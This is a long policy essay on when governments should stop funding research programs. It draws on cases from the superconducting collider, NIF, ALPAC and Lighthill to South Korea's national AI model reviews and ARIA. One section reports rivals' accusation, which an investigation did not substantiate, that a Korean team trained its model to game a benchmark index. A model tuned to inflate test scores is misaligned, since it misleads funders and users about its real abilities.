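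Cato's *R&D Boondoggle* summarizes Cohen and Noll's argument that politicians have an incentive to use technology programs, like other government spending, to reward constituents. A design study employs a few specialists, and few legislators would notice if it ended. Political support would grow once construction begins and money reaches factories and building firms in many districts. Engineers may find evidence that the technology will not work at about the same time, because they learn most when they start to build. Officials would then face more opposition to stopping the program than they would have faced a few years earlier.

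The same incentive helps explain why cancellations often come late and have little to do with results. Legislators who value a program for its contracts won't abandon it over a failed test, but they may if a budget crisis makes it compete with something their voters want more. In *Federal Research* (1992), GAO expected Congress to become more likely to keep funding the collider as construction advanced, even if costs rose and other countries did not contribute. Congress ended the project 18 months later. More than 80 percent of the work remained, so the strongest local interests may not have had time to form.

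The House's decision was defensible under the basic stopping rule, because finishing the collider would have cost at least another $9 billion and the $2 billion already spent was a sunk cost. But the members who voted to end it seldom made this argument. Some wanted to reduce the deficit and others wanted the money for social programs, and these reasons would also have justified cancelling the station.

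A national AI program could end up in either project's position. The US Genesis Mission has partners in many places, so it may gain defenders as the station did. Most of the public money in South Korea's frontier program will go to Nvidia, which has no voters in Korea, though the domestic firms in the venture will have plenty of influence. In either country, kill criteria are easiest to agree on before the government announces the contract winners.

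### The deadline missed at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility in California is the best argument against strict deadlines. It fires lasers at a tiny capsule of hydrogen to make the hydrogen fuse. Its central goal was ignition, the point at which the reaction releases more energy than was needed to start it. A two-year campaign to achieve ignition ended without success in September 2012. The facility had cost $3.5 billion, according to Scientific American.

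The Department of Energy's *Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) records that in May 2012 the government asked outside reviewers to estimate the chance of ignition by the end of the year. One review found that the shell around the fuel was either pushing the fuel inwards too slowly or mixing with it. But Physics Today's *Ignition effort may be slowed as Livermore facility misses milestone* reports that a second panel urged the government to continue, and objected that a deadline on "an experimental discovery science program" is often unrealistic.

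The schedule had depended on computer simulations. A government official later admitted that the laboratory would have reached ignition on time if the simulations had been accurate, according to Physics Today's *NIF to shift emphasis after the facility’s failure to achieve ignition*. The missed deadline was therefore strong evidence that the simulations were wrong, but much weaker evidence that the lasers could never achieve ignition.

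Missing a deadline can be weak evidence that a facility will never succeed. Suppose reviewers gave the facility an even chance of ever reaching ignition, and thought that a facility capable of it would still miss a two-year deadline four times out of five. A facility that could never reach ignition would always miss. Missing the deadline would then lower the chance of eventual success only from 50 to 44 percent. An AI laboratory that forecasts its model's performance from smaller models could face the same problem, because a bad result might mean that the forecast was wrong and the model just needs more time.

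After 2012 the government kept the facility open but planned to cut the share of its time spent on ignition from 80 to 50 percent, leaving more for other work, including experiments that support the country's nuclear weapons. The laboratory achieved ignition in December 2022.

Closing the facility in 2012 would have saved its running costs, but not the $3.5 billion already spent. At an illustrative $300 million a year, the saving by December 2022 would have been about $3 billion, less the cost of shutting down. Ending only the ignition research would have saved at most half of that, because the building and much of the staff would have stayed for the weapons work. Either way, the country would have lost the first ignition, and closing the whole facility would also have prevented a decade of other experiments. A skeptic could still argue that $3 billion would have done more good elsewhere,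 since the experiment did not produce a usable source of electricity. But if the facility had been closed in 2012 because it seemed unable to reach its goal, that judgment would have been wrong.

Replacing the deadline with expert judgment would not have guaranteed a better answer. In December 2021, a year before the success, the agency in charge still believed that the facility as built would not reach ignition, even though it had recently set a record for energy output. The agency had proposed a tighter budget, while Congress was planning to add money, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2021). Legislators may have wanted to protect a laboratory, but they helped preserve a program its own agency doubted.

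This one success does not justify a rule that every late program deserves another ten years. The agency came close to such a rule in December 2012, when it reported finding "no compelling information" that the approach could not work, as AIP noted in 2016. Almost any unfinished program would pass that test, because researchers can rarely prove that something is impossible. The funder could instead ask the laboratory in advance which results would count against its approach. It could also set firm deadlines for work the laboratory controls, such as a planned series of experiments, and hold a termination review if a discovery is late.

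### Grants that ended without criteria

Strict rules can end sound research by mistake, but vague rules also put research at risk. In 2025 the Trump administration ended thousands of research grants, often without saying that the work had failed. Through executive orders, it directed agencies to find and end grants that promoted diversity programs, dealt with gender identity, or otherwise did not fit its priorities.

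In response, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, ended hundreds of grants worth over $780 million, according to the law firm Feldesman's *U.S. Supreme Court Allows Hundreds of NIH Grant Terminations to Stand* (2025). Technology Networks' *NIH must restore terminated research funding* (2025) quotes a letter in which NIH staff estimated a higher total, $9.5 billion since January, apparently because they counted more kinds of terminations. The National Science Foundation (NSF) ended about 1,600 grants worth more than $1 billion, from a yearly budget of $9 billion.

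Some researchers could only guess why they had lost their funding. One NIH grant for a study of immune cells in the eye was ended with $490,000 still to be paid. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* found no definite reason for the decision, but reports that the proposal described the cells' remarkable "diversity."

Courts have disagreed about how much protection grant holders have. In June 2025 William Young, a federal judge in Boston, called the NIH terminations in his case "arbitrary and capricious," the legal term for a decision without adequate reasons. He ordered the agency to restore more than 900 grants, and it stopped canceling others for a time, according to *NIH Stops Canceling Research Grants Following Court Ruling* (Edwards, 2025). In August the Supreme Court let the terminations stand and split such disputes between two courts, so researchers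 may now need one lawsuit to challenge a policy and another to recover their money.

Researchers at the University of California had more success in court. In June 2025 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the NSF and two other agencies had wrongly ended their grants (Science, 2025). After the Supreme Court's decision, she ordered the NIH to restore its grants to them too, and explained why that decision did not bind her in this case. Her order also covers future terminations by form letters that give no specific reason, according to a later report in Science (2025).

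The NSF has had more success in court in Washington. Judge Jia Cobb refused to halt its grant terminations while a lawsuit against them continued. She quoted a federal regulation that lets an agency end an award that "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities," according to E&E News' *Trump’s NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants*. In March 2026 she let part of the lawsuit proceed, including the claim that the agency's change of priorities was unlawful, according to Bloomberg Law's *National Science Foundation Fails to Escape Suit From Academics* (2026).

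The regulation Cobb quoted is a continued-need criterion that lacks a measure, a threshold and a date, and the agency that applies it can change its own priorities at any time. A national AI program with similar wording in its contract could meet every published target and still lose its funding after an election.

Kill criteria should therefore bind the funder as well as the laboratory. If a team passes its review, the contract could require the ministry to release the next tranche, with exceptions only for listed reasons such as fraud or a newly discovered danger. An elected government must still be able to change its research priorities, but the contract can require it to state that it is changing policy, publish the team's results alongside the decision, and pay for an orderly shutdown. At the collider, the department expected severance to cost $78 million, less than 1 percent of the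 cost of finishing the machine. A similar payment in an AI program would be cheap, and it would give good researchers a reason to join even if they expected the government to change.

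## How did earlier public AI programs end?

Governments have funded AI research since the 1950s and have ended several large programs. In the first two cases, machine translation in the United States and basic AI research in Britain, outside reviewers chose their own standards years after funding began. A later American speech program had numerical targets from the start and met them, but the government declined to fund its successor.

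### Machine translation in the United States

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that turned a few carefully chosen Russian sentences into readable English. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation then funded machine translation for about a decade. The goal, according to ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), was text that would eventually be "indistinguishable from text written by an American scientist." The agencies had no rule for what to do if the researchers fell short.

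The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in 1964 at the agencies' request, with John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories as chair. Two members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned (Hutchins 1996, *ALPAC*). The committee decided that research deserved support if it was intellectually challenging and relevant to an agency's mission, or if it clearly promised an early practical benefit. The committee concentrated on the second standard because the agencies had mostly wanted practical results.

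Machine translation did badly by that standard. In one test, people reading uncorrected machine translations of physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The Air Force had people correct its computer's output, and the corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words and took 109 days on average. A government service that used freelance translators charged $16 per 1,000 English words and guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days. It had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in a typical month. ALPAC in effect applied a continued-need criterion, and it wrote that it might have taken a different view if there had been "some pressing need" for machine translation.

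Some of the ALPAC report's comparisons were weak. ALPAC calculated that human translation was cheaper for any document with more than 20 readers, assuming that uncorrected machine output took twice as long to read. Using the 21 percent figure from the physics test instead would raise the break-even point to at least 75 readers, although this ignores the loss of comprehension. Hutchins also objects that the committee compared general systems, two of them still prototypes, with the 1954 demonstration, which was built to handle a small set of sentences.

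The committee wanted basic research to continue, and Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. The academy's science policy committee had asked him for a figure because it feared agencies would use the report to cut that field too.

Hutchins writes that the ALPAC report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for about 20 years. But he also lists projects at Washington, Michigan and Harvard that had closed before it appeared, and one at Texas that lasted until 1975. Nelson (1967) found a small number of projects still running, including those at Texas and the CIA. The report probably accelerated a decline that had already begun. Because no rule specified what cut should follow a bad review, the agencies could cut more than the reviewers had advised.

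ALPAC's technical judgment held up for at least a decade. Locke wrote in *Machine Translation* (1975) that computers still could not predict meaning. Hutchins's later history, also titled *Machine Translation*, describes the field's revival in the 1980s with new methods. Machine translation is now an everyday tool, but it depends on computing power and collections of text that nobody had in 1966, so another ten years of funding might not have brought it much closer. The committee was more clearly mistaken about the need for translation, because it considered only the American government's demand for translations from Russian and overlooked businesses that would want to trade in many languages.

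### The Lighthill report in Britain

By the early 1970s the Science Research Council, which funded British university science, was worried that AI research was not delivering what its supporters had promised. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) reports that researchers at Edinburgh and Sussex were also asking for expensive American computers. The council's chairman asked James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, for an independent survey. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had given him a preliminary steer. Lighthill spent 39 days on the survey.

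The council published Lighthill's review with four replies in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill approved of AI research that aimed at practical automation and of computer models that helped to explain the brain. He was much harsher about the work in between, which he called "building robots," though it included programs that played chess or understood simple English. He thought this work had achieved little and contributed too little to the other two areas.

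Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten choices at each step must consider 10 billion sequences to look ten steps ahead, and two more steps multiply that number by 100. Programs avoided the problem only when people supplied detailed knowledge of the task. He concluded that a program's success in a tiny artificial world, such as a table of colored blocks, was poor evidence that it would work in a larger one.

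Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the work Lighthill disliked was basic research with its own aim of finding the principles behind intelligent behavior. He argued that the practical and biological work depended on it for ideas and trained people. He added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion for years and were studying rules of thumb that reduce the search. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh group, compared robots to wind tunnels, which engineers build to test theories of flight. He also complained that Lighthill had not consulted the leading American researchers.

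Both men worked at universities that stood to lose money, but Sutherland conceded that much British work was about seven years behind the American laboratories. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who had joined Michie's department in 1967, and Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, largely sided with Lighthill.

The Stanford researcher John McCarthy thought Lighthill had missed the field's main purpose, but he accepted some of the criticism. In his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he complained that many papers reported that a computer had done something new but did not explain how. He also admitted that some colleagues had published predictions that failed. McCarthy himself lost a £250 bet that chess programs would improve beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978. His bet had a date and a measurable result, which the council's grants lacked.

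Lighthill made no costed recommendations and left the decisions to the council's committees. Bushell writes that funding for basic AI research soon dried up. It is hard to say how much of the damage at Edinburgh came from the report, because the department was already in trouble. Its members had quarreled over administrative work and access to computers, and one of its leading scientists had left in 1970.

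Lighthill refused to speculate beyond the year 2000, and he was right that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence before then. He was too pessimistic about narrower tasks. He thought machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach," but banks were using computers to read handwritten checks by the 1990s. In 1997 a chess computer beat the world champion.

The council's successor began to change course within ten years. According to Agar, Needham, who had supported Lighthill, co-wrote a 1982 review that recommended significantly upgrading Edinburgh's staff and facilities. Lighthill maintained that his report had helped Edinburgh by allowing the university to reorganize. Even if he was right, Britain had to rebuild a field in which it had been an early leader.

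### The speech program that met its targets

Lighthill also wrote that the large sums spent on machine recognition of ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted." By then DARPA had started a new attempt, the Speech Understanding Research program. It followed a 1971 study in which a group of scientists led by Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon University proposed specific targets for a five-year effort. Several of these scientists later led teams in the program, so they had helped set the targets for their own work.

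One of them, Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon, compared the targets with the results in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*. His university's best system was called Harpy:

| | Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Connected sentences from many speakers | Connected sentences from male and female speakers |
| Vocabulary | 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Task | A narrow task with a grammar to suit it | Requests for documents |
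| Semantic errors | Under 10 percent | 5 percent |
| Computing needed | About 300 million instructions per second of speech | About a tenth of that |

A semantic error changes the meaning of the sentence, so a system that transcribes "the" as "a" may still pass. Reddy called the program one of the few cases in AI research in which a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget.

Harpy succeeded late. Carnegie Mellon's first system, in June 1972, got 69 percent of sentences wrong across a range of tasks. The next, Dragon, still got 51 percent wrong in April 1974. A reviewer who drew a straight line through those two results would have predicted an error rate of about 27 percent in September 1976, when the university first demonstrated Harpy. Sentence errors are a stricter measure than semantic errors, but the projection would still have looked like failure. An automatic stop at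 the halfway point could have ended the program before it met its targets. Reddy thought the most important reason for its success was that his group built several throwaway systems and learned from each. A strict interim target might have discouraged that.

DARPA nevertheless declined to fund the follow-on program the researchers wanted. The usual explanation is that officials had hoped for a machine people could talk to freely, while Harpy understood only sentences that fitted its grammar.

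This limitation came from Harpy's design. Its programmers compiled the permitted sentences and their pronunciations into one network in advance. Harpy then searched for the path through the network that best matched the sound, dropping unlikely paths as it went. At any point in a sentence, it chose only among the words that the grammar allowed next, which could be far fewer than the 1,011 in its vocabulary. A request phrased in an unexpected way would not be in the network.

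Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system, made semantic errors in 16 percent of sentences with the same vocabulary and simple grammar as Harpy, and in 26 percent with a more complex grammar. The targets limited the number of words but did not specify how hard the grammar had to be, so a team could make the test easier within the rules by using a simpler grammar. Hearsay-II's designers wanted it to cope with sentences that broke the expected pattern, but this counted for little under the targets.

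Harpy had other limits. It matched sounds against templates made for each speaker. In a separate test on spoken digits, the error rate rose from 2 to 7 percent when 20 people shared one set of templates, and telephone lines raised it as high as 11 percent. Reddy acknowledged that Harpy's method needed a lot of memory and would not extend easily to vocabularies of more than 10,000 words.

The researchers still had a good case. DARPA had accepted the 1971 targets, which explicitly allowed a narrow task and a suitable grammar. If the agency wanted free conversation, it could have tested the systems with officers who asked for documents in their own words. It could also have set a minimum average number of words that the grammar had to allow at each point. But the targets didn't oblige DARPA to fund another five years after a pass, and an agency may reasonably decide that a successful experiment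 has answered its question.

Later events suggest that DARPA stopped too soon. It returned to speech research in the 1980s, and Carnegie Mellon was again among the leading groups. The most durable idea from the first program was arguably Dragon's use of a Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states and calculates the most probable chain. Harpy had kept Dragon's network but dropped its transition probabilities. Researchers later returned to the statistical approach, which dominated speech recognition for decades. Harpy's score showed that one system could do one task, but it was a poor guide to which idea to fund next.

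### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project in 1982 and spent more than ¥50 billion on it over ten years. The goal was a new kind of computer that would use many processors at once to draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. Early plans also included machines that would converse in ordinary language. The ministry ran the project in three stages through a central institute, with researchers on loan from Japanese electronics companies.

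The institute built working parallel machines and software for them, so it could report progress on its hardware targets. But ordinary computers improved so quickly in the same decade that few customers had reason to buy specialized ones. Interest in logic programming, on which the institute had based its designs, also faded. The institute largely failed to achieve its ambitions for conversation.

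The project ended in 1992, at the end of its planned term, and the ministry gave its software away for free. A small follow-on project ran for a few more years. The end date limited the cost of a false continuation, although the last stage went ahead when the case for special hardware was already weak. With a continued-need test between stages, the ministry could have checked whether a standard computer would soon run the same programs as fast for less money. It might still have continued, since the project was also training a generation of young engineers, but it would have had to defend the decision on those grounds.

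### Strategic Computing in the United States

DARPA began its Strategic Computing program in 1983, partly in response to Japan. The agency planned to spend about $1 billion over ten years on faster chips, parallel computers and AI. It tied the research to three military applications: a self-driving land vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage battles. DARPA hoped that working on these demanding applications would advance the basic technology, and it published a timetable for the abilities it expected.

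The vehicle followed a road in public demonstrations from 1985 and became faster over the next two years, but it was still far from able to cross open country on a battlefield. Shadows and changing light could confuse its vision system, and the team spent much of its effort preparing for the next demonstration.

Changes of leadership then changed DARPA's goals for the program. The director who had launched it left in 1985. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician skeptical of AI's claims, took over DARPA's computing research office. He cut AI funding sharply and favored parallel computing. DARPA ended the vehicle project near the end of the decade, while other parts of Strategic Computing continued and eventually merged into a wider federal program on high-performance computing.

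Schwartz had good reason to doubt the project, because the vehicle was unlikely to be useful to the Army soon. But the timetable did not specify which missed capability would end the project, so the decision depended heavily on who was director. A different director could have seen the same demonstrations and funded another five years.

Work on self-driving vehicles continued after the military project ended. Carnegie Mellon had begun its own series of self-driving vans with Strategic Computing money, and in 1995 one of its vehicles steered itself for most of a trip across the United States. DARPA revived the field with its desert races in 2004 and 2005, and companies now run driverless taxis. Ending the military vehicle project while leaving a university team able to continue may have been better than keeping or closing everything. The large demonstration cost far more than the research,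 and its deadlines may have been slowing the research down.

### The British supercomputer

In August 2024, less than a month after taking office, Britain's Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans inherited from the Conservatives. They included £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and £500 million for computing power for AI research. Labour said the Conservatives had announced the projects without setting aside the money. The university had already spent about £31 million on a building for the supercomputer.

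In June 2025 the same government promised up to £750 million for a supercomputer at Edinburgh. Ministers had changed their spending plans and had come to see computing power as central to economic growth. The machine's performance could not have influenced the decision to drop it or the later decision to fund it, because nobody had built it. Published performance criteria would therefore not have protected the project. Money in an approved budget might have, because the government would then have had to cancel existing spending rather than decline to provide new funds.

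A later report called for long-term funding to match the national supercomputer's official status as critical infrastructure, according to DDI's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Such funding would help researchers plan and make it harder for the next government to cancel the machine for short-term savings. But supercomputers age within a few years, so a commitment that also covered every replacement could leave Britain paying for equipment it no longer needed.

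## What do the review rounds in today's public AI programs show?

South Korea has held two reviews in which teams building its national AI model could lose their public support, and three did. After one of them objected, the government published the scores, so outsiders can now recalculate the result under different rules.

### Two teams out instead of one

The Ministry of Science and ICT planned to drop one of the five original teams after the first review, according to Digital Today. On 15 January 2026 it dropped two, one led by Naver Cloud and the other by NC AI.

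Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, scores from ten outside experts for 35, and scores from 49 professional users for 25. LG AI Research did best in all three parts and scored 90.2 in total, against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*. Naver Cloud passed the benchmarks, but the ministry disqualified it because its model was not independent enough. The project required each team to train its model from scratch, starting from new weights (the learned settings that determine how a model processes information). Naver Cloud had used open-source components for video and audio. The license allowed this, but the ministry found that the team had not rebuilt the components' weights with its own data. The ministry gave no such reason for cutting NC AI, which presumably lost on points.

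The independence rule came closer to a kill criterion than anything else in the project. A team could not offset a failure on it with a good score elsewhere, and the rule eliminated one of the country's largest internet companies. But disputes about borrowed code and components began only after the teams had shown their models in December, when it was too late to change them. There would have been less to dispute if the rule had listed the permitted components before training began.

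The ministry then had three teams instead of the planned four. It could have continued with three, but it opened the fourth place to any qualified company, including the two it had just eliminated. An eliminated team could therefore have regained its support without a formal waiver. Critics objected that the government had changed its own rules, and Naver chose not to reapply.

When the competition reopened, Motif Technologies, a startup that had failed to get into the original five, won the place. By August its model had the highest score of the four on an international index. The reviewers who chose the first five teams may have overlooked it, which is an argument for letting new teams into a program after it has started.

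### How the team with the best benchmark score lost

The ministry announced the second result on 18 August. It had kept the split of 40, 35 and 25 points but changed what went into each part, as 서 (2026) describes in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. Of the 40 benchmark points, 25 came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking run by an evaluation company, and 15 from a test by the National Information Society Agency, a Korean public body. Of the 25 user points, the heads of 49 AI startups awarded 15 and a panel of 185 members of the public awarded 10.

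Motif's model scored 47 on the index, Upstage's 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31 (Lee 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry said that Motif ranked tenth in the world and had the best model from outside the United States and China (Lee 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It still eliminated Motif because the company had the lowest total.

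The published figures are consistent with dividing each team's index score, out of 100, by four to get its competition points, out of 25. Motif's 16-point lead over LG on the index therefore became 4 competition points. User ratings were also worth up to 25 points, but the best and worst teams differed by 5. Expert scores were worth up to 35 points and separated the teams by only 2.4.

Each part's influence depends on its weight multiplied by how widely its marks vary. The index scores covered 16 percent of their scale, the user ratings 20 percent and the expert marks about 7 percent. The expert marks therefore did the least to separate the teams, even though the experts had more points to award than any other single group of judges. A funder can find this out in advance by running its formula on the previous round's results.

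The table shows how much the conversion mattered. The index points are a quarter of each index score. In the last column, the best contestant gets all 25 points and the others get a proportional share.

| Team | Index score | Index points, of 25 | All other points, of 75 | Actual total | Total if the best contestant earns 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 8.8 | 61.8 | 70.6 | 80.4 |
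| Upstage | 37 | 9.3 | 60.6 | 69.9 | 80.3 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 7.8 | 61.2 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Motif | 47 | 11.9 | 53.9 | 65.8 | 78.9 |

Under the second conversion, LG would have been eliminated and Motif would have stayed, even with the same models, experts and users. Different weights could also have reversed the result. If the ministry had made the index worth more than about 38 points instead of 25, and scaled everything else down to fit, LG would have finished last.

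The ministry had reasons for its choice. The project is meant to produce models for Korean companies and public bodies to use, and Motif came last in every part except the index (장, 김 and 이, 2026, *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"*). The ministry had also agreed on the criteria with the teams and announced them. But the index was the second review's most direct measure of progress towards the project's 95 percent target. Three-quarters of the points depended on other things, and neither review required teams to meet the target to stay in the competition.

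The totals are also a poor measure of progress because the ministry changed the tests between reviews. In January, it used 13 well-known international tests, which it later replaced with the index. LG's total fell from 90.2 to 69.0, yet the ministry said in August that the gap between the Korean teams and the world's best had narrowed. The experts' average mark was 28.5 in January and 28.75 in August. They may have judged each model by what they expected at the time, which is reasonable for choosing between teams but would hide improvement or decline across the whole field. Keeping even a few tests unchanged would have let the ministry track each team's progress between reviews.

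### Motif's objection

Motif accepted its elimination but objected nine days later, according to 유 (2026) in *모티프, '승복' 9일 만에 '번복'···독파모 이의제기 셈법은*. It asked for the detailed scores, an explanation of the conversion and the experts' reasons. It also asked whether users had known whose model they were testing, but it did not ask to return.

The raters could have known whose models they were testing. The ministry had decided against blind tests because a user can often identify a model with a single prompt (이 2026, *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까*). A member of one of the competing consortia told 이 that brand recognition might have affected the ratings. LG and SK Telecom are much better known in Korea than Motif. However, Motif finished 3.2 points behind LG, and its deficit in the user ratings was at most 5 points, so familiarity alone would have had to account for most of that deficit to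 change the result. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung also said that the public panel had not affected which team was eliminated (안 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*). The startup heads' ratings were worth 15 points and could have mattered more.

The ministry had at first published only the top score and the average for each part, to protect the companies from harm. After the objection it released all the totals. Motif then questioned how the ministry had chosen the experts and how they had marked. People at rival companies complained that Motif kept changing what it objected to, but one of them agreed that outsiders could not tell what the experts' marks meant.

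A public agency dismissed the objection on 10 September. Its notice reportedly gave no reasons, and the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately (김 2026, *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*). The decision may have been correct, since Motif had taken part under the published weights, but companies deciding whether to join the next program could not check whether it was. The ministry could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing a worked example of the conversion before the review, when no team knew whom it would favor.

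### Did anyone game the benchmark?

AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, approached several of the teams around a conference in July. It suggested that its data and methods could raise their scores on particular benchmarks, according to industry sources in 서 (2026), *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. It later announced that it was the only data partner for Motif's model. Rivals accused Motif of "benchmaxing", or training a model to do well on a specific test. Motif replied that the partnership was meant to improve the model's performance as an agent, not only its benchmark scores.

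The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate. The company found no evidence that the model had systematically memorized answers or been fitted too closely to the test, so the ministry left the accusation out of the scoring. This is fairly weak evidence of innocence, because Artificial Analysis sees a model's answers but not its training. The ministry was better placed to find out, because its experts had read the teams' training logs in January to check their independence. They could have used the same access to see what data a team had bought and how its scores changed afterwards.

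Motif's results do not settle whether it gamed the international index. A team that trained for one index might well come first on it and last on everything else, but so might a small research company with a powerful model and little experience of building products. Motif was only 0.7 of a point behind the leader on the state benchmark, where gaming the international index would not have helped.

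Training for a test can also make a model better at the tested tasks, which may be useful in itself. The problem arises when the funder treats the score as evidence of other abilities, such as understanding Korean or working in a factory. Companies still in the competition have called for benchmarks to count for less in the third review. All of them scored below Motif on the index, so they have an interest in the change. Someone at one participating company warned that giving benchmarks less weight would give more influence to the experts, whose marking was already harder to follow.

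서 (2026) collected several alternatives from academics and industry experts in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University wants a range of benchmarks for different abilities, because a good model should do well on any of them. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would use the international index only as a pass mark, or give it 20 to 30 percent of the weight. He argues that with a higher weight, the national budget would end up serving a foreign leaderboard. He would measure usability by response time, running costs and results in real workplaces.

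A drawback of a pass mark is that teams just below it gain the most from gaming the index. Under the ministry's formula, 3 extra index points from gaming added 0.75 of a point to a team's score. With a pass mark of 40, the same 3 points could save a team at 38 from elimination. The choice of pass mark also matters as much as any weight. A mark of 30 would have let all four teams through in August, while a mark of 40 would have left only Motif.

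A measure of real use would be much harder to game, but Korea lacks the data. Ahn told 이 that there is no objective record of how many companies have adopted the domestic models or how much they use them, so reviewers must rely on their impressions. A ministry that wants to use adoption as a progress criterion would need to start collecting these figures at least one review before applying it.

### A safety score without a safety threshold

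The project has scored safety in both reviews, but only as a small part of the state benchmark. In August, that benchmark covered seven fields: mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction following. If the fields counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points out of 100. A team that scored zero on safety could have made up the loss with 9 more points on the international index.

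The ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, so the experts may also have considered safety. But no safety result would have eliminated a team regardless of its total score, as the independence rule did. When a funder adds all the marks, high marks for capability can make up for low marks for safety. A minimum safety standard separate from the total would prevent this, provided the ministry could decide what to measure.

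### From one project to a larger one

On 27 August, the day Motif made its objection public, Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon questioned whether a system designed a year and a half earlier still suited a field that was changing every three to six months. By late September, his ministry was reportedly considering whether to hold the final review. The ministry said it had not decided whether to end the project, and Bae promised that the review would go ahead. The selection of two finalists, originally planned for the end of 2026, has been moved to February 2027.

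The government explained its doubts by pointing to Claude Mythos, a model that the American company Anthropic previewed in April. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, replied that American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began. He has a point, because the plan should have included a forecast of foreign progress from the start, though few forecasters in 2025 expected such fast progress.

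The new frontier program followed within weeks. The government plans to spend 4.7 trillion won on it, about 39 times the 120 billion won the ministry expects to spend on processors for the three remaining teams in the third round. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University told Lee that the first project had also set out to build a frontier model. A government that falls short of a goal and then spends far more on nearly the same one may be showing escalation of commitment.

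A more favorable explanation is that the first project showed the government what success would require. Ryu said that companies in the competition had told the ministry they could not reach the frontier if it kept dividing processors among them, and that they would need to pool their resources. If so, the government would have been right to reconsider its method, and may have done so without being influenced by past spending. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see what the ministry expects the larger program to achieve and which result would lead it to stop.

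Ryu has also said the competition left a stigma on the companies it eliminated (Nam). This makes joining the next program riskier. Naver declined a second chance, and Motif said it would not take part in the third round regardless of the outcome of its objection. Ahn suggested judging the government's claim that it wants to develop the whole industry by what happens to an eliminated team in the next six months. Ryu ruled out special help for Motif, which can apply to other programs like anyone else. A few months of continued access to processors would cost little by comparison and would make it easier for reviewers to eliminate a team that still has promising work.

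### A kill criterion nobody wrote down

In Britain, ARIA ended part of a program in 2025 with far less trouble. Its Safeguarded AI program had planned to award £18 million to a nonprofit that would develop the machine learning needed for AI with mathematical safety guarantees. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). It canceled the award shortly before applications closed.

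Program Director David Dalrymple described the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous year, every leading model had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, were consistent with this. He now thought companies would soon develop many of the abilities he had planned to fund. He told two colleagues that he would probably choose none of the applicants. One colleague, the agency's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the idea on a call.

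The decision applied the criterion of continued need soundly, and later progress supports it. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that by May 2026 one AI model had rebuilt a 16,000-line program that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Dalrymple's forecast was broadly right, although writing software is not the same as proving that it is safe.

Several things made it easy to stop. ARIA had not yet chosen a winner, so no large team depended on the money. Dalrymple could move the £18 million to another part of his own program, which was building tools for checking mathematical proofs, so he kept his whole budget. He had designed the part he ended, which research on escalation suggests makes stopping harder. But the idea had become less necessary because others were succeeding, and this was probably less painful to admit than a failure would have been.

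But the decision also depended on luck. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that he could abandon the selection so late. If his colleague had not asked the question, ARIA would probably have finished reviewing the applications, and might have made an award because the process was meant to end with one. The applicants had spent months on proposals without knowing what kind of AI progress would make their work unnecessary.

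ARIA could have used the same evidence to write a trigger, such as a promise to hold a termination review if METR's measurements passed a stated level before the award. This would have warned applicants and guaranteed that somebody considered whether to stop. But the trigger might have relied on the wrong measurements, because in early 2024 nobody knew which ones would matter. In its current call for cybersecurity projects, ARIA warns applicants that it may make no awards in a given cycle or close the call early. This leaves ARIA free to stop but gives applicants no idea when it would do so.

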